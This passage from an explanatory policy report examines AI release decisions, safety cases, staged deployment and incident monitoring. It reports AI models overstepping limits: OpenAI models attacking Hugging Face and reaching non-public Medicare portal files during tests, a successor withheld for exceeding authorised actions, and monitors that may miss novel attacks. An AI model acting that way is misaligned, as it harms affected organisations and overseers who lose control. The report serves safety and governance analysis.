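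This time, uncertainty affected development as well as release. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and used automated monitors to watch the model's reasoning and actions during training and testing. Safeguards that started only at release would come too late, because an unreleased model with these abilities can do damage from inside the company.

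Within four weeks, OpenAI had enough new evidence to conclude that Astra was Critical. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Some of the test material might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better than its predecessor on that test, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by experts, it broke out of a web browser's protections and took control of a well-protected operating system. A company that had waited for proof would have spent those four weeks without the stricter controls, although the model already had the capability.

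OpenAI released Astra two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's most capable broadly deployed model. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI had delayed parts of its development and release, and warned that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious link to cybersecurity. These limits also create a safety risk, because defenders who can't use the model will find fewer flaws before attackers do.

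It is unclear how much of the delay was due to uncertainty about Astra. OpenAI also paused certain training for two weeks after some of its other models attacked the company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used the pause to improve its monitoring and isolate its tests. One large training run remained on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards.

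In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release, planned for October, of a successor called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. The doubt was about the model's own behaviour, and blocking malicious users doesn't help if the model exceeds its instructions while working for an honest one. This is the only one of the four cases in which the developer withheld the model, and outsiders can't estimate what OpenAI lost by doing so.

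### Safety cases

A rule-out standard specifies when a developer should add safeguards, but the developer still has to decide whether they are enough. The developer can open that judgement to criticism by making a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), "safe enough" means that the system does not pose unacceptable risks.

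A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into narrower claims, and gives evidence for each. Readers can then check whether any claim lacks evidence and whether the main claim could be false even if all the narrower ones are true. They can't make these checks from a list of test results, because it doesn't show what each result is supposed to prove.

OpenAI's September post on Astra contains most of the material for one. Its main claim is that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and it considers two ways in which that could turn out to be false: an attacker could misuse the model, or the model could act without authorisation. Set out as a safety case, the argument would look roughly like this:

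| Claim | OpenAI's evidence | What a critic could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can't get serious help from Astra | It refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Other checks cover what it doesn't refuse. | How many of the other 8.5% do those checks stop? |
| Astra won't attack other systems on its own | It never tried to in tests that tempted it to, while its predecessor tried in 56%. | Would it behave the same way in situations unlike the Hugging Face attack, on which OpenAI modelled the tests? |
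| If it does, monitoring will stop it | Automated monitors check its reasoning and actions. OpenAI believes its earlier safeguards for released products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. | Would the monitors catch an attack of a kind nobody has seen? |

Suppose the other checks, tested on their own, stop 90% of harmful requests. If the two layers failed independently, 0.85% of harmful requests would get past both. But a request disguised well enough to fool the model may also fool the checks, which would make the true share higher. A safety case would therefore need evidence from tests on all the layers together.

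How the model is released matters just as much. In case B, the developer might be able to argue that its safeguards make the model safe enough under controlled access. If it publishes the weights, evidence about those safeguards no longer counts, and it would have to show that the model is safe without them. If it couldn't, it would have no safety case for publishing, even though nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

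A safety case can still be wrong. Its writers usually want approval, and they can't rebut an objection that hasn't occurred to them. Someone with no stake in the release should therefore have access to the unpublished evidence and try to refute the case.

### Developers as their own judges

In all four cases, the developer chose the tests, interpreted the results and decided whether its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI said government agencies and selected safety organisations would also test Astra, but the decision to release it remained OpenAI's.

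Developers have some good reasons for this arrangement. Their staff know the models best and can test them within days. Publishing everything could also be dangerous, and Anthropic withheld details of the attacks it was most worried about to avoid encouraging them. That is a good reason to keep information from the public, but a weaker reason to keep it from an auditor bound by confidentiality. Illinois already lets developers restrict how auditors handle sensitive material, so similar restrictions could let an outsider review the judgement of risk itself.

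Developers have shown some caution so far, since both companies chose safeguards when they were unsure what their models could do. But this mostly meant extra computing, some annoyed users and a few weeks of delay, so it is weaker evidence of what a developer would do if caution meant giving up its best product for a year. The GPT-6.1 decision is stronger evidence, although its significance depends on how long OpenAI holds the model back.

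### Rules that can change

A developer can also change its own rules. In May 2025, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, in effect from February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't ready, and relied more on published safety plans and risk reports. Critics had complained about earlier changes. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of retreating from a specific commitment in its first policy, from September 2023.

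Some changes to developers' safety rules are reasonable. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before its models came close to the most dangerous levels, so it had to guess where to set the thresholds. A rule can also turn out to be too strict. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

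Outsiders can therefore learn more from the timing of a change than from the change itself. A developer that raises a threshold because new research shows that an old test overstated the danger can explain this before it tests the next model. If it waits until a model has crossed the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it made the change because of the research or because of the model. A developer could avoid this suspicion by applying each change only to models it hasn't tested yet, but the state laws don't require this.

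### Competitors

Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic would also no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over other developers. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their influence and their ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed OpenAI to relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after OpenAI had confirmed that the risk had changed and publicly announced the adjustment. OpenAI also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

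The argument is sound when equally capable models are already free to download. But a developer often has to predict whether its competitors will release such models, and each may expect the others to release theirs. Two developers might both be willing to hold back a model if they were sure the other would too. If neither is sure, both may release, and each could cite the other as the reason.

Competitor clauses also treat uncertainty in the opposite way to a rule-out standard. Anthropic adds safeguards if it can't tell whether a model has a dangerous capability, but the clause gives it a reason to continue if it can't tell whether it has a significant lead over competitors. A company that follows both rules could release a model in circumstances in which it had once promised to stop.

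A developer could reduce this problem by publishing its evidence that a competitor was about to release a comparable model, and by offering to pause if the competitor also paused. A law that applied to every developer would remove much of the reason for the clause, since obeying it would not put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. New York's original prohibition would have worked this way for releases in the state, but it could not have stopped a developer abroad from publishing model weights for anyone to download.

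## What can be done about effects that appear only after deployment?

Even the strictest release decision relies on what people know at the time, and some effects don't exist until the system is in use. For example, doctors might write vaguer notes in response to software once it is running, and caseworkers might grow careless about flags once they start seeing them. The agency in case A therefore has to do part of its assessment during use, which only helps if it can still change or stop the system in response to what it learns.

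### Collingridge's dilemma

Judge Wright had found a timing problem in the breeder reactor programme. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the same problem for technology in general. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. In the software's first month, the agency could cancel it cheaply but would know little about its effects. Three years later the agency might know that doctors had changed their notes, but the staff who decided claims by hand would have left, and the housing office would have built its own procedures around the agency's decisions.

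Collingridge also proposed remedies, which Genus and Stirling say in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers have often neglected. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that people can correct, and making performance less sensitive to mistakes. The agency could follow this advice by still deciding one claim in ten without the software. That would cost about $2 million a year out of the $20 million saving, but it would keep some staff in practice and give the agency a group of claimants to compare with the rest.

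The dilemma is worse for some harms than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that regulators have done fairly well when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant. They have found it harder when the harm depends on how people respond, or when the technology is a broad capability without clear limits. Wrongful refusals in case A are fairly familiar, so the agency can plan to count them before it starts. The vaguer medical notes and the model in case B fall into the harder group, because the notes are a response by people outside the agency and the model is a broad capability.

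### Staged release and limits on use

Starting small is the most direct way to learn about a deployment's effects while the deployment is still easy to change. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) describes staged release as starting with few users and applications and widening access as monitoring increases confidence in the model's safety. Its description also includes a stage of controlled access before a developer publishes any weights. A staged release preserves some of the option value of waiting and produces data that waiting wouldn't.

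Each stage provides evidence only about the people and uses it includes. If the agency starts in its best-staffed offices, it will learn little about overworked caseworkers. If the developer in case B first gives access to vetted biologists, it will learn how well the model serves honest experts, but not how attackers might misuse it. The agency can address this by choosing offices at random, but the developer would have to pay testers to behave like attackers.

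Developers can also limit who uses a system and what it can do. Uuk and colleagues list identity checks for users of high-risk models, bans on high-stakes applications, and restrictions on functions such as browsing the web or carrying out long tasks without supervision. In case A, the agency could exclude patients treated by phone until the software can read their notes.

Limits on functions are usually easier to enforce than limits on people. OpenAI has a system to detect users who return after it has closed their accounts for breaking its rules on violence. But it did not discover that the perpetrator of the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had used a second ChatGPT account until the person's name became public. This failure happened in an ordinary public deployment, where OpenAI controlled the model throughout.

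### How many cases it takes to see a rare harm

The size of a stage determines which harms it can reveal. If a harm strikes each case independently with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n cases is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a harm that strikes 1 in 10,000, the chance is 63% after 10,000 cases and reaches 95% after about 30,000. As a shortcut, assessors can divide three by the probability. With a million valid claims a year, the agency would wait this long for a 95% chance of seeing a harm once:

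| Frequency of the harm | Valid claims needed | In a tenth of offices | In every office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 11 days | 1 day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Under 4 months | 11 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 years | Under 4 months |

A small launch limits the damage but slows learning by the same factor. A six-month launch in a tenth of the offices covers about 50,000 valid claims, which is enough to detect the harm in the second row. There is only a 39% chance of seeing the harm in the third row, so not seeing it in those six months would be weak evidence that it doesn't occur.

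The table also assumes that someone recognises the harm every time it occurs. If the agency hears about only one case in ten, it needs ten times as many claims as the table shows. Harm is hardest to recognise when it looks like something common. Suppose that 1 in 200 claimants would die in a given year anyway, and that wrongful refusals kill another 1 in 10,000. Among 50,000 claimants, the agency would expect 250 deaths without the software and 255 with it, but chance commonly moves such a total by 16 in either direction. Counting deaths would not reveal the extra five, so the agency would have to find out what happened to people after it refused their claims.

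### A monitoring plan for case A

The agency should choose its indicators and thresholds before launch, because afterwards budgets and careers will depend on the system, and managers can find reasons to dismiss a bad month's figures as unusual.

Suppose the agency launches in a tenth of its offices, without the extra phone calls. Those offices refuse about 330 flagged claims a month, and if the trial on old files was right, about 10% of these refusals are wrong. A plan with two indicators might look like this:

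| Indicator | Threshold | Action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals found when independent staff recheck 200 random refusals a month, including those nobody appealed | 30 or more (15%) | Switch off the flags within two working days, decide claims by hand, and recheck every refusal from the past three months | The head of claims |
| Reports from claimants, clinics or caseworkers of a harm that isn't in the assessment | Three independent reports of the same harm within three months | Halt expansion, investigate, and publish a revised assessment within 30 days | An official outside the claims department |

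If the true error rate stays at 10%, a monthly sample will reach 30 errors by chance about once in five years. If the software lacks data on phone appointments, the earlier figures imply that about 20% of refusals will be wrong, and the first month's sample will almost certainly reach the threshold. Overwork among caseworkers is harder to detect because it would raise the share only to about 15%. A single sample would then reach 30 only slightly more than half the time, though the chance over three months is about 90%. A threshold of 26 would detect the overwork in the first month about 80% of the time, but would also cause a false alarm roughly every ten months. Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how disruptive it is to switch the flags off.

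The second indicator is meant for unforeseen effects, which no error rate can measure because nobody has defined the error. If no reports arrive, there may be no new harm, or people may not know where to report it, so the agency should ask clinics and advice centres directly every few months.

### Monitoring and reporting duties in the EU

The developer in case B would have monitoring duties under the European Commission's Code of Practice. After release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to gather information that could show a systemic risk to be unacceptable. It suggests anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, regular conversations with affected groups, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Signatories must also usually give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay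 publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Independent evaluation is valuable because outsiders may look for effects that the developer never listed.

Measure 7.6 requires signatories to reassess a model and update its Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for releasing it has been materially undermined. Examples include a serious incident or near miss, a material change in how people use the model, and any condition the developer had named in advance. If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For other triggers, it must finish within "a reasonable amount of time". Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

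The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are more exact. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. If it lacks some of the facts, it records that and reports anyway. Every deadline runs from the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, so one that monitors poorly can report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

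The AI Act sets monitoring and reporting duties for high-risk systems such as the one in case A. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life under a written plan. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. These duties won't bind the agency or its provider until the postponed high-risk rules apply.

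### How long discovery took in 2026

Two incidents in 2026, neither of which involved an ordinary deployment, show how much time can separate an event, its discovery and its disclosure. The July attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test that OpenAI ran without the safeguards it uses for public products. In June, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, while it was being evaluated. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

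The dates for the first come from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Those for the second come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, and from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

| Step | Hugging Face | Days since start | Medicare portal (Australian dates) | Days since start |
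|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event begins | 8 July | 0 | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI identifies its own model's role | 20 July | 12 | By 12 August | Up to 54 |
| Affected organisation knows | By 16 July | Up to 8 | 11 September | 84 |
| Public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 13 | Late September | More than 95 |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, which shortened the whole sequence of events. Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, did not notice the breach there. OpenAI found that breach only because it reviewed old test records after the Hugging Face attack. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A monitoring plan that relies on victims to complain would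 have failed in the Medicare case.

The Medicare delay also had several causes, which need different remedies. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and only better monitoring could have shortened that. Another 29 days passed before it wrote to Services Australia. Kwon said it wanted to understand more of the facts first. A five-day limit like the Code's, running from when OpenAI recorded the incident on 12 August, would have expired on 17 August. But the Code requires reports to European authorities, so OpenAI could have complied fully without telling anyone in Australia. OpenAI sent its warning to a general inbox for security tips, where Services Australia staff saw it about 36 hours later. They took the portal offline on 15 September, five days after the email.

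KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and told the New South Wales government about a later incident within 48 hours. One fast disclosure is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many incidents the new monitoring misses.

In September the company also published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which its models depart from their instructions or safety limits. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify outsiders, have no fixed timetable. The Medicare breach would probably have been one of these, so the scheme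 is least definite about when OpenAI will disclose the incidents that matter most to other people. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that several of the first six cases were discovered on 25 May, 114 days before publication.

In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, between 70% and 91% of the experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that sharing reports of incidents and security threats would effectively reduce that risk. These opinions date from 2024 and rest on the assumption that the law would require such measures and that companies would carry them out well. Reporting also depends on companies noticing incidents. In both of the 2026 incidents, the company took days or weeks to notice what had happened, even though it had complete records of its own tests. A developer whose customers run its model inside their own products may have far fewer records to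 search.

### Withdrawal and compensation

Once monitoring reveals a serious harm, someone has to be able to stop the system. The Code requires signatories to withdraw or recall a model where that is necessary to keep its risks acceptable. Australian officials could switch off the Medicare portal within hours of confirming the fault because the portal published statistics and made no payments. The agency in case A can't stop paying benefits, so it can withdraw its software only if enough people still know how to decide claims without it. It should practise working without the software before the launch and once a year afterwards, since a plan to "return to manual processing" may become unrealistic without anyone noticing.

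Withdrawing the system prevents further harm but doesn't compensate people already harmed. The agency could promise back pay with interest, plus a fixed sum for each wrongful refusal so that claimants wouldn't have to prove how much they suffered. At $5,000 a person, 4,000 wrongful refusals would cost $20 million, which is the entire saving. The agency could reduce that bill by looking less hard for errors, which is a good reason to give the monthly recheck to staff who don't answer to the claims department.

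Insurance can also help, because an insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to inspect the system and charge more for a dangerous one. But insurers need past claims to set a price, and unforeseen effects have none. Insurance also can't cover the full cost of the worst outcome in case B. Suppose the developer and its insurers could pay at most $100 billion towards an epidemic that costs $1 trillion. The release would then look profitable to them until it added 2% to the probability of an epidemic, which is ten times the increase at which society would break even. Compulsory insurance would narrow that gap only as far as insurers were willing to raise the limit.

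### Where learning from use fails

All these tools work only if somebody can see how people use a system and can change it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall them or see what people do with them on their own computers, so the last useful stage of monitoring is the period of controlled access before release.

Slow social effects are hard to assess because there is often nothing to compare them with. If the agency first measures the quality of medical notes two years after the launch, it can't tell whether doctors have become vaguer or always wrote that way. It could record a baseline now, for example by having doctors score 500 notes for detail, and keep some districts without the software for comparison. This works only for effects that somebody suspects, though a broad baseline may cover others. When a general-purpose model spreads through a whole country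 within months, there may be no district left without it.

Monitoring can detect a catastrophe too late to prevent it. If a model has 100 million conversations a week and each has a 1 in 100 million chance of leading to an epidemic, there is a 95% chance that at least one will do so within three weeks. A developer that tracked only epidemics would have no warning before the first one. It therefore has to set its thresholds on earlier signs, such as a rise in serious attempts to get help with pathogens, or a tester getting past every safeguard.

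The nuclear power and aviation industries have learned a great deal from minor failures of this kind. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes their safety partly to several layers of protection and to the small number of competent organisations that run the riskiest facilities, which makes monitoring and shared learning possible. A developer that controls access to its model can copy much of this arrangement. But if a novice downloads the weights, nobody can count his failed attempts at misuse, because they produce no blocked requests.
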